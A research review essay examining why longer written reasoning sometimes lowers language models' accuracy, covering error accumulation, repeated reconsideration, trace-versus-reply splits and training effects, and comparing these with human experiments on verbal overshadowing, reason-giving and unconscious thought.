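Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate rises during a trace. They suggest that as the text grows, attention spreads more thinly and the model loses track of the current state of the problem. They gave twelve models puzzles that require rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Accuracy fell below 50% at depths from 19 to 31, depending on the model.

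For GPT-4o, the researchers estimate an error rate of 0.02 + 0.001d at step d. The probability of completing m steps without an error is then at most:

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

This gives 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, whereas a constant error rate of 2% would give 55% for 30. The researchers fitted the rates to the same results, so the close match is expected. However, a statistical test favoured a rising error rate over a constant one.

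However, depth measures how difficult a puzzle is, not how long a model reasons about it. Deeper puzzles are harder to plan, so the results don't support the paper's claim that extended reasoning causes the failures. When Guo and colleagues encouraged the models to reason for longer on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which is within the noise. In 21% of failed traces, the model failed because it stopped too early.

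The evidence that attention is responsible is also limited. Attention became more spread out as traces got longer, and models whose attention was more spread out on a puzzle tended to be less accurate, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But attention spread and accuracy both change with depth. The researchers estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate.

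Guo and colleagues tested their account against the one Wu and colleagues propose by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length. Accuracy on deep puzzles rose by only 0.9 points, which they take as a sign of a limit in the architecture. They had expected a gain of at least 5 points if the rival account were right, but they chose that threshold themselves, and Wu and colleagues never predicted it. A test on one small model also can't show that more training would fail. Guo and colleagues themselves think both mechanisms probably contribute.

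### Distance from the examples and a wrong rule

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a model must find the rule behind a few examples and apply it to a new case. In one task, the examples show how some lists of numbers turn into others. Across nine datasets and 16 models, direct answers were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than answers given after written reasoning. In two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they added more.

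One hypothesis was that reasoning lowers accuracy simply by separating the examples from the answer. To test this, the researchers had six models recite up to eight Shakespeare sonnets, or count down from as high as 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. The researchers also placed reasoning that the models had already written before the examples, so that the answer again came right after the examples. Accuracy rose substantially but remained below that of direct answers.

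Distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two datasets the recitations did less damage than real reasoning, even when they were longer. Distance also doesn't always matter much, since random tokens changed accuracy by at most about four points on the multiple-choice questions that Ballon and colleagues used. It may do more harm when the answer depends on a set of examples in the prompt.

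The researchers then tested whether the models inferred the wrong rule or failed to apply the right one. On two datasets with known rules, they had the models write out the rule in one test and apply the correct rule in another. The models were worse at writing out the rule than at applying it. Writing out a wrong rule can change the answer a model would have given directly, and so can fixating on distractors. Some experiments on people point to a similar problem.

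The models also reached many correct answers without finding the rule. On MiniSCAN, where they translate phrases into an artificial language, they answered 16.7% of questions correctly with reasoning, but stated and applied the rule correctly on only 5.3%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an implicit process, similar to direct answering, continues alongside the written reasoning and sometimes produces the correct answer when that reasoning fails.

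The supporting analysis covers questions that models answered correctly with reasoning. Cases with a wrong stated rule and a correct direct answer were 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN as cases with a correct stated rule and a wrong direct answer, and 7.5 times as common on the number lists. But the direct answers came from separate runs, so the ratios don't show that an implicit answer was present while the model reasoned. They could simply reflect that the models were better at answering than at stating rules.

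Reasoning models didn't clearly avoid the problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5%), while the smaller QwQ-32B averaged 13.5%. These models are old by current standards, and newer ones may be better at finding rules.

### Repeated reconsideration

A model that keeps reconsidering its answer can lose correct answers even if each round of reconsideration is usually harmless. As a constructed illustration, suppose that each round turns a correct answer into a wrong one with probability 0.02 and a wrong answer into a correct one with probability 0.10. If p is the current accuracy, accuracy after the next round is:

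0.98p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.88p

Accuracy stops changing at p = 0.10 / 0.12, or about 83%, and each round closes 12% of the remaining distance to that level. With the same two probabilities, accuracy on a task that starts at 90% falls to 85% after ten rounds, while accuracy on one that starts at 50% rises to 74%.

These are net figures, so they don't show the many answers that changed from correct to wrong. In the task that starts at 50%, 18% of the model's initially correct answers become wrong at least once during the ten rounds.

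*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same equation to models that repeatedly revise an answer, with separate probabilities for each question. It calls the level at which accuracy settles an upper bound, but that level is a lower bound for a task that starts above it. The theory assumes that the model has access only to its latest answer in each round. Within one reasoning trace, the model also has access to everything it wrote earlier, so the probabilities may change from round to round. The illustration also gives every question the same risk of a loss, whereas a few problems accounted for many of the losses in the traces from *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*.

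Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues explain the rise and fall differently in *Does Thinking More always Help?* They propose that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied without making its reasoning better. In their mathematical model, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the best answer. If Δ is the distance between the two centres and S is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is:

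exp(−Δ² / 2S) / √(2πS)

The reward is highest when S = Δ². If the model's answers are centred far from the best one, adding variation at first brings more of them close to it, but too much scatters them again. If they are centred on the best answer, any added variation lowers the reward. Real answers to a mathematics problem don't lie on a line like this, since a number close to the right one is still wrong.

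The researchers repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the answers are more varied, rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136.

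But the entropy figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy. On MATH-500, entropy reached 3.0 while accuracy was still 78.3%. Even if the unit is bits, entropy that high would require more than 1,000 equally likely wrong answers to each question. The measure therefore probably includes differences in how the model words its answer, so it is weak evidence that the answers themselves became more varied.

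A better test would track each question's most common answer as the trace grows. That answer should stay the same if longer thinking only adds variation, so a change from right to wrong would mean the reasoning has moved the model towards a different answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that a majority vote over several independent traces works better than one long trace with the same total number of tokens. But as with the results of Hammoud and colleagues, majority voting could produce that gain whatever causes the errors.

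### Habits of rechecking

Training could explain why models reconsider answers they already have. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, describe how GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, assigns credit within a group of traces for one question. If the reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every token in a trace receives the same training signal:

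(R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose six of eight traces are correct. Every token in those six gets a signal of +0.58, including any needless "wait", and every token in the other two gets −1.73. Training therefore makes a harmless recheck more likely when it appears in a correct trace. A recheck that makes the answer wrong gets the negative signal, so training should discourage it, at least on questions like those in the training set.

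Such a habit can sustain itself. Ding and colleagues took 100 responses without the word "wait" from the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and inserted it once. Over the next 20 positions, the model's probability of writing "wait" was about 100 times as high as before. This model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it may have copied the habit instead of acquiring it through rewards.

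Incorrect responses from this model contained twice as many words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" as correct ones. As with trace length, the difficulty of the problems could explain the difference, so the researchers made the model much less likely to write these words. It then used about 1,000 fewer tokens per response, but its accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed. If rechecking often made correct answers wrong without fixing others, accuracy should have risen.

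The share of failures that Ding and colleagues attribute to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%. Since accuracy stayed about the same, the model must have failed more often in other ways. Suppressing the words may also have prevented some useful corrections, which would have hidden any benefit from preventing harmful ones.

One study that Hu and colleagues cite found that reflection rarely changed the model's answer, which also suggests that most rechecking is harmless. Another study they cite links overthinking to a conflict between the model's first, intuitive answer and its later reasoning. An early correct answer would be most at risk in such a conflict, but the conflict alone doesn't show which answer is right.

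Reinforcement learning also does not always leave models with longer traces than they need. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, its traces got shorter as its accuracy improved. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that several training algorithms led to a similar final length for a given task and model. Traces were longer on harder tasks and shorter in stronger models. Excess rechecking is therefore more likely to result from particular training data and conditions than to be an unavoidable effect of rewarding final answers.

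### A correct trace and a wrong reply

Sometimes the written reasoning is correct and the error appears only in the final answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) had models answer a question and then face eight objections in a row, such as expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. None of the objections contained new evidence. In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but it replied D.

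Li and colleagues looked at the first time Qwen3-32B moved from a correct answer to a wrong one on a set of general-knowledge questions. In thinking mode, the trace still reached the correct answer in 50.7% of these cases, while the reply was wrong. With thinking switched off, the figure was 12.8%. They conclude that the separate reasoning creates the gap between trace and reply.

That conclusion leaves out a large benefit of thinking. With it, the model abandoned only 12.0% of its initially correct answers, compared with 30.1% without it. Multiplying the figures shows what changed:

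| Share of initially correct answers | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning stayed correct, reply became wrong | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Reply became wrong without correct reasoning | 5.9% | 26.2% |

Thinking prevented most of the failures that lacked correct reasoning, while the number of splits, where the reasoning was correct, increased slightly. Splits therefore made up a larger share of failures mainly because there were fewer failures of the other kind.

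The researchers used a language model to identify the conclusion of each trace. A second model, GPT-4o, checked 100 cases where the trace was supposedly right and the reply wrong. It identified the same conclusion in 86, no clear conclusion in 13, and a different one in 1, so some of the traces were ambiguous.

They also checked which answer the model would give if forced to choose immediately after its reasoning. The correct letter was the most probable in 84% of the split cases, and its average probability across all split cases was 0.82, so the model usually lost the correct answer while writing its reply. Splits were most common when the user had named a specific wrong option, which suggests that the user's text influenced the reply more than the trace's conclusion did.

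Having the model rewrite its reply to match the trace made its answers less accurate. On the general-knowledge questions, the rewrite corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and turned 56% from right to wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this to the trace containing the user's wrong option as well as the right one.

There is little evidence from other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the split in 9 of 17 changed answers on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B showed it in 2 of 9. The researchers had switched off Gemma's thinking mode, so it reasoned within its reply.

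### Which mechanisms need a correct answer to lose

Two of the illustrations above can produce the same decline in accuracy. In the example of accumulating errors, accuracy fell from 38% with five steps to 27% with 24, although no trace replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In the reconsideration example, accuracy falls from 38% to 27% in six rounds if the two probabilities are swapped, so that losses are more common than corrections. That decline is the share of answers that changed from correct to wrong by the last round, minus the share that changed from wrong to correct.

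Repeated forced answers along traces that end wrong could separate the mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Does the model need a correct answer first? | Expected forced answers before the wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors or losing track | No | Mostly wrong throughout |
| Distance from the examples | Yes, one it could give directly | Correct at first, then less reliable |
| Wrong written rule | No | Wrong once the model has written the rule |
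| Reconsideration or rechecking | Yes, though it may be a guess | Correct until a round of reconsideration changes the answer |
| Added variance | Only if accuracy falls from the start | More varied, with the same most common answer |
| Split between trace and reply | Yes | Correct until the end of the trace |

The mechanisms can also combine. In the Tuesday example, the model reconsidered its correct answer, Thursday, and then wrote a wrong rule for counting days. If it still often abandoned Thursday when it reconsidered without writing that rule, reconsidering alone would be enough to cause the error.

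## What experiments on people show about deliberation that impairs judgment

People can also do worse after thinking a question over or putting their thoughts into words. Psychologists have tested this in face recognition, consumer choice, rule learning, sport and logic, and researchers have since given versions of some of the tasks to language models. One of the human effects was reproduced in a large replication, but another well-known one was not.

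Most of these experiments compare people who deliberate with people who do something else. If deliberating helped some people and harmed others, the difference between the groups understates the harm, because the gains offset some of it. The same applies when comparing a model's accuracy with and without reasoning.

### Describing a face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published the best-known of these experiments in 1990. Participants watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them described the robber while the rest did an unrelated task. They all then tried to pick him out of a line-up, with the option of saying he wasn't in it. Those who had described the robber identified him 25 percentage points less often than the others. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

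Later studies gave mixed results. A 2001 meta-analysis found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.12, and one critic suggested that journals had published only the successes. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore had many laboratories repeat the experiment following a plan fixed in advance.

The plan mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the video and then wait 20 minutes for the line-up. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) recounts approving the plan without noticing the change in timing. When he learned of it, the team added a second round with the original timing before analysing any results.

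| Experiment | When participants described the robber | Drop in correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, Experiment 1 | 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 25 points |
| 2014, same timing | 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 16 points |
| 1990, Experiment 4 | Just after the video, 10 minutes before the line-up | 22 points |
| 2014, similar timing | Just after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 4 points |

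With the original timing, the laboratories found an effect about two-thirds as large as the original. With the early description, they found very little effect (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2 points), far below the 22 points found in 1990. Small early experiments often overestimate an effect, because researchers are more likely to publish them when chance has enlarged the result. Schooler accepts that this could explain why the effect shrank, but he suspects something else is also involved.

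The two rounds differed in the delays both before and after the description, so comparing them can't show which delay matters. An earlier experiment by Finger and Pezdek suggests it is the delay after, since the effect weakened when they left more time between the description and the recognition test. If so, descriptions do less harm in police work than in the laboratory, because witnesses rarely see a line-up immediately after giving a description.

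In 1990, describing the robber made participants more likely to pick the wrong man and more likely to say that the robber wasn't there. In the replications, it made only the second error more common.

### Why describing a face might impair recognition

There are three main explanations, which Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, compare in detail.

When a witness describes a robber's face, the description may alter the memory or compete with it. Faces are hard to put into words, so the description will contain errors, and the witness may later rely on it instead of on what the robber looked like. In a wine-tasting experiment, describing a wine impaired later recognition in untrained wine drinkers, who could presumably taste more than they could put into words, but not in trained experts or people who didn't drink wine. A follow-up experiment assigned people to training either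 in how mushrooms look or in concepts that are easy to verbalise. Describing a mushroom made recognition worse after the visual training but better after the conceptual training.

Many studies found no relationship between how well people described a face and how often they recognised it. If errors in the description caused the impairment, people who gave worse descriptions should have recognised the face less often. Such errors also do not explain why describing a different face, or a car, impairs recognition. In one experiment, participants saw 13 faces and described only the last, yet their recognition of the other 12 also suffered.

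Describing a face may change how people look at faces in general, which would help explain these results. People recognise a face as a whole but describe it feature by feature, and they may still be attending to single features when they see the line-up. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without descriptions by showing participants large letters made up of small ones. Participants who reported the small letters then identified the robber less often than a control group, and those who reported the large letters identified him more often. If the change is temporary, that would also explain why listening to music or working on a maze before the test can remove the effect. But hardly anyone had tried to measure the change directly when Chin and Schooler were writing.

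Describing a face may instead make people more reluctant to choose anyone. Clare and Lewandowsky found that participants who had given a description did worse when the culprit was in the line-up but better when he was absent, because they more often declined to choose. When participants had to choose someone, the description made no difference. The pattern of errors in the 2014 replications fits this explanation well. But other experiments found an effect even when participants had to choose. One group of researchers measured caution separately from the ability to tell old faces from new ones, and found that the ability had declined. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to be responsible in different situations.

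In all three explanations, the witness may still have the original memory. According to *At a loss from words*, the term "overshadowing" reflects the hypothesis that the description obscures this memory without erasing it. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, cites another of the 1990 experiments in support. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler supposed that people consult an accurate visual memory first and a less accurate verbal one afterwards, so they predicted that limiting the time for recognition would reduce the damage, and it did.

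Researchers have reported similar effects for voices, music, colours and maps. The findings most relevant to reasoning concern thinking aloud. In a 1993 study, thinking aloud impaired performance on insight problems, which don't lend themselves to step-by-step analysis, but not on analytic problems. In another study, it made East Asian Americans worse at reasoning problems but did not affect European Americans. None of these effects is as well supported as the one for faces. Schooler says that he got the effects on insight problems, analogies, music and maps more easily at first than later. *When do words hurt?* reports that changing the final memory task can weaken or even reverse the effect.

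### Giving reasons for a preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked whether analysing a preference makes it worse. In their first study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that varied widely in quality, according to trained experts. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. All of them then rated the jams.

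The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the control group's ranking had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for the students who had given reasons. With only five jams, rank correlation is a coarse measure. Swapping the first and third jams in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.6, so fairly small changes of opinion could produce a gap this large.

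In the second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the two exercises did harm in different ways. People who look for reasons may settle on ones that are easy to put into words and then give them too much weight. People who go through every attribute may find something good and something bad in each option, and so distinguish less between them.

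The MIT Press Reader raises two objections to the jam study. The students' ratings agreed closely with the reasons they had just written, which may only mean that they wanted to look consistent. Most of them tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to give their reasons from memory. In an early version of the study, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to settle the matter.

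It is also unclear whether the students who gave reasons made a mistake. A student who prefers a jam that experts dislike may simply have different tastes, whereas a witness who fails to identify the robber is wrong. Wilson and Schooler themselves concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making." Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons might even be better informed, but argue that the change can still do harm because people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone.

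No large direct replication of the jam study seems to exist. The course study is a reason to take the effect seriously, but the effect's size is uncertain.

### Leaving a decision to unconscious thought

In 2004, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a stronger claim, that people choose better between complicated options if they stop thinking about them for a few minutes. Participants read about several apartments, cars or flatmates, one attribute at a time. Before choosing, they either thought about the options or did an unrelated task. In a 2006 study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 60% of the distracted participants chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated, the rate expected from random choice. Dijksterhuis attributed such results to unconscious thought, which he believed could handle far more information than conscious thought.

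Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Acker tested 98 students in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* and didn't find it, then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence for it. The largest effects came from the smallest samples. A 2011 meta-analysis by supporters of the theory found a modest benefit overall and identified the conditions that seemed to strengthen it. But Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) met those conditions in the series of experiments in *The unconscious thought advantage* and still didn't find a reliable effect.

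Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then repeated one of those experiments with 399 students. Each student chose one of four cars and one of four apartments. Every option had 12 properties. Nine were desirable in the best option, six in each of the two middle options and three in the worst. The students saw each property for 2.5 seconds. They deliberated before one of the choices and solved word-search puzzles for three minutes before the other.

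Participants chose the best option 61.9% of the time after being distracted by puzzles and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, which is not a significant difference. Treating the two choices as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the difference, from 3 percentage points in favour of deliberation to 11 in favour of distraction. Distraction may therefore still help slightly, but not by as much as in the 2006 study.

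The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis was that distraction makes no difference. The other was that it helps about as much as it had in six earlier experiments by supporters, in which 62% of distracted participants and 31% of deliberating ones chose the best option. The results were about 8 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

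Nieuwenstein and colleagues combined 61 results from published studies and their own. Of these, 45 were not significant, 12 significantly favoured distraction and four significantly favoured deliberation. The significant results in favour of distraction came from the less precise studies. On average, distraction improved choices by 0.15 standard deviations, but after a correction for missing unfavourable results, the improvement fell to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

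The measure of a good choice was also questionable, because researchers often counted every property equally, so a car's cupholders mattered as much as its fuel economy. In later studies, participants said how important each property was to them, and most chose the option that their answers favoured, whether or not they had deliberated.

Longer deliberation did not improve choices in the large replication. Students who could take as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and those who had to deliberate for three minutes chose about as well. They could not look at the properties again, so longer thought gave them no new information.

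### Looking for rules, explaining and attending to movements

In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules, called an artificial grammar. They could then judge whether new strings followed the rules with better-than-chance accuracy, although they couldn't fully explain how. In a 1976 experiment, people Reber told to look for rules did worse than people who only tried to memorise the strings. But Reber and colleagues later found that looking for rules helped when the strings were arranged to make their structure easier to see, and some other researchers found no difference between the two instructions.

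Explaining examples can have a similar effect. In two experiments on learning categories, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked some participants to explain why each example belonged to its category. Explaining often helps people learn, but here it impaired learning when the apparent pattern had exceptions, because participants who explained looked for a broad rule and applied it too widely. The participants were still learning the categories, so explaining mostly kept them from acquiring the right answers rather than displacing answers they already knew.

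Attention can also disrupt a skill that people already have. Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues found that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they attended to their swing than when they attended to a series of sounds. In a similar experiment, experienced right-footed footballers dribbled worse with their right foot when they attended to its movements, but better with their less skilled left foot. Novices did better with either foot when they attended to its movements. The usual explanation is that practised movements no longer need step-by-step control, so imposing it breaks them up. The effect of attention therefore depends on how well a person has learned the particular movement.

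### Answering at once and then again

Unlike these experiments, the two-response method records a person's answer before they deliberate. Participants answer a question immediately, then see it again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. The first response is the closest human counterpart of a forced answer.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used the method in four experiments with 419 people in total. They chose problems in which an intuitive answer conflicts with the correct one. In one type, a group has 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person drawn from it at random is strong. Most people say this person is a boxer. But engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so "engineer" is the better answer unless strength is at least 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. In the other type, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises.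 For example, "roses are flowers" is true, but it does not follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water".

To limit deliberation in the immediate answers, the researchers allowed only three seconds for them in one experiment. In another, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while answering, and a third combined both constraints. The results hardly differed from those of the fourth experiment, in which participants were only told to answer quickly. The table gives averages over all four.

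| Immediate answer, then final answer | Engineers and boxers | Logical conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Participants corrected a wrong answer about three times as often as they abandoned a correct one on the first type of problem, and not quite twice as often on the second. This was partly because they had more wrong answers to correct. They abandoned about 10% of their initially correct answers on the first type and about 8% on the second, and corrected 15% and 11% of their initially wrong ones.

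Some of the correct immediate answers that participants abandoned must have been lucky guesses, because each problem had only two options. Participants were also less confident in answers they later changed. But guessing can't explain most of the correct immediate answers, because participants tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next.

The control problems, in which the intuitive answer was also correct, give some idea of how many changes are due to carelessness or passing doubt. In one version, the group has 995 boxers and 5 engineers. Participants still abandoned 2% of their correct immediate answers on the first type of problem and 6% on the second. For logical conclusions, this rate was only about two percentage points higher when intuition and logic disagreed.

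Bago and De Neys were mainly testing a common theory that people reach correct answers to such problems by deliberately overriding a wrong intuition. In their experiments, 75% of the correct final answers on the first type of problem and 88% on the second had been correct from the start, so deliberation often just confirmed an answer people already had.

Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, applied the method to 50 versions of one puzzle. In the original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Of 62 participants, 38 gave mostly wrong immediate and final answers throughout. Another 14 gave a correct final answer to the first puzzle and usually stayed correct. The remaining 10 started out wrong but found the solution, typically while deliberating.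 After one such correction, their immediate answers to later puzzles were usually right. No participant mostly changed correct immediate answers to wrong final ones.

These tasks favour deliberation because the researchers chose problems on which intuition is usually wrong. The same method might show a different balance of gains and losses with faces or preferences. People may also be less willing to change an answer they have just given, which would hide both gains and losses. Because each person answered each problem only once at each stage, the results don't show how often the same person would have given the correct answer again.

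### How well each effect has held up

The evidence is strongest for verbal overshadowing in face recognition, the only one of these impairments with a large successful replication. When the harm depends on the task or on a person's skill, the same kind of deliberation often helps on other tasks or for people with a different level of skill.

| Effect | Standing |
|---|---|
| Describing a face impairs recognition | Secure, but only a few points when the description comes long before the test |
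| Thinking aloud impairs insight problem solving | Less secure, with smaller effects in later work |
| Giving reasons makes preferences worse | Uncertain in size, and dependent on expert opinion as the standard |
| Looking for rules impairs learning | Conditional on how easy the rules are to find |
| Explaining impairs learning | Conditional on a misleading pattern with exceptions |
| Attending to movements impairs performance | Conditional on skill, and reversed in novices |
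| Distraction leads to better complex choices than deliberation | Failed in a large replication |
| People abandon correct immediate answers to logic and probability problems | Real but uncommon, and outnumbered by corrections |

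## Which human mechanisms carry over to language models

An impairment in people is a reason to expect one in a language model only if its cause also applies to the model. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this idea to search for tasks on which written reasoning makes models perform worse. They took six tasks from psychology on which thinking makes people perform worse. They expected the cause to limit models too in three of them, because the difficulty seemed to lie in language itself or in a preference for general patterns. In the other three, the difficulty seemed to come from something that models don't share with people, such as a small working memory.

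### Six tasks on which thinking makes people worse

The researchers asked each model for only an answer in one run and for reasoning followed by an answer in another. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the changes in the other models. The apartment task has three scores because the researchers varied how clearly the best apartment stood out.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Other models |
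|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars | 87.5% | 64.4% | Six fell by 2 to 9 points, one rose by 2 |
| Matching faces | 64.0% | 51.2% | All five fell, by 2 to 14 points |
| Rules with exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds | Two Claude models needed more than twice as many rounds |
| Logical inconsistency | 51–53% | 74–94% | From a loss of 8 points to a gain of 32 |
| Tilted cups | 38% | 40% | From a loss of 8 points to a gain of 1 |
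| Choosing apartments | 47%, 57%, 80% | 45%, 56%, 87% | Two Claude models gained 1 to 15 points |

The published paper reports large drops in performance on the tasks involving grammars, faces and exceptions, and mixed effects on the other three tasks, with "positive, neutral, and negative changes".

In the grammar task, a string of letters is valid if it traces a path through a small hidden network. The researchers built 100 such networks. For each one, they showed the model 15 valid strings and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the rest had one letter changed. GPT-4o's direct answers were far more accurate than chance. If a model answers some yes-or-no questions reliably and the rest at random, a score of 87.5% means that it answers 75% of them reliably, while 64.4% means 29%.

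OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, got 57.7% of a subset of 440 strings right, 36.3 points below GPT-4o's direct answers. Although this compares two different models, GPT-4o itself dropped from 94.0% to 62.5% on 440 strings when it reasoned, so reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap.

In one of its failed answers, GPT-4o wrongly stated that all the example strings had seven letters and rejected the valid string DGBDQC for having six. Only six of the 15 examples had seven letters. Every pair of neighbouring letters in DGBDQC also occurs in the examples, so a rough sense of which letters go together would have been enough to accept it.

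In the logic task, models judged whether two statements could both be true. People get worse at this after explaining how contradictory statements could both be true. GPT-4o's direct answers were hardly better than guessing, so it had few correct answers to lose, and reasoning helped it a great deal. Reasoning mostly lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by up to 8 points. Liu and colleagues say these two models were the best at answering directly, which would fit the human pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on all three sets of direct answers and gained slightly from reasoning.

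In the cup task, the goal is to work out how full a second glass must be for both glasses to start pouring at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Reasoning before answering did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models, but their scores without it, 35% to 42%, were not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

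Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the mixed results. Adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever makes deliberation harmful. For example, an agent that had to store the apartments' features in a separate memory might do worse after deliberating.

They also tested whether choosing tasks from psychology was better than choosing at random for finding cases where reasoning hurts performance. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning. In 100,000 random samples of 50 earlier results, none had a larger average drop with reasoning. The test overstates the evidence because results from several models on one task aren't independent. The 50 results also include three large drops by Llama 3.1 70B on the apartment task, where the model often failed to give any answer after reasoning.

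### Tests on later models

The models in that study date from 2024, and most reasoned only because they were prompted to. Later studies have tested related tasks on models trained to reason, but they have not repeated the same six tasks on current models.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave eight models records of games with hidden rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as one for a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. Three of the four reasoning models were small, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o graded every answer, including its own, against the true rule.

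In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini on three artificial languages. When the models learned letter grammars from feedback, both improved with practice, and GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate. In a language with two kinds of phrase, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, while GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the valid ones. When asked to explain, o3-mini often wrote that it had found no rule and had accepted only sentences identical to the examples. In the third language, which had regular and irregular plurals, o3-mini used the regular ending about as often as human adults did, and GPT-4o used it much less.

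These results suggest that the harm extends to some models trained to reason. But comparing one model with another gives weaker evidence than switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

### How a model's situation differs from a person's

Unlike a witness, who describes a robber he can no longer see, a model describing a face can still attend to the image, and the hidden states it computed from that image don't change. An experimenter can't inspect what remains of the witness's memory.

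A model's own words also become part of its input. When GPT-4o wrote that every string had seven letters, that false sentence became input for every later token, in the same form as the examples. People also remember what they have said, but verbal overshadowing seems to fade with time or after an unrelated activity, whereas a false sentence stays in a reasoning trace until something removes it.

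People can keep only a few items in mind at once, while a model can attend to thousands of tokens. The model still has to pick out the relevant ones, and Guo and colleagues attribute errors in long reasoning to limits on its ability to do so.

Because of these differences, a similar drop in accuracy doesn't show the same cause. The table lists what we would expect to find in a model's hidden states if each human mechanism carried over. The verdicts are based mainly on behaviour, because nobody appears to have tested these predictions on the tasks where thinking makes people perform worse.

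| Human mechanism | What it predicts for hidden states | Tested? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of detail in words | Visual detail stays readable at the image but fades from the states that follow a description | Only indirectly | Unknown |
| Search for simple rules | The correct class is readable before the model writes a rule, and the rule's class afterwards | No | Carries over |
| Shift in the kind of processing | Describing one thing changes how the model processes an unrelated one | No | Unknown |
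| Overweighting of reasons that are easy to state | Facts in the written reasons gain influence, while better predictors stay readable but lose it | No | Carries over in part |
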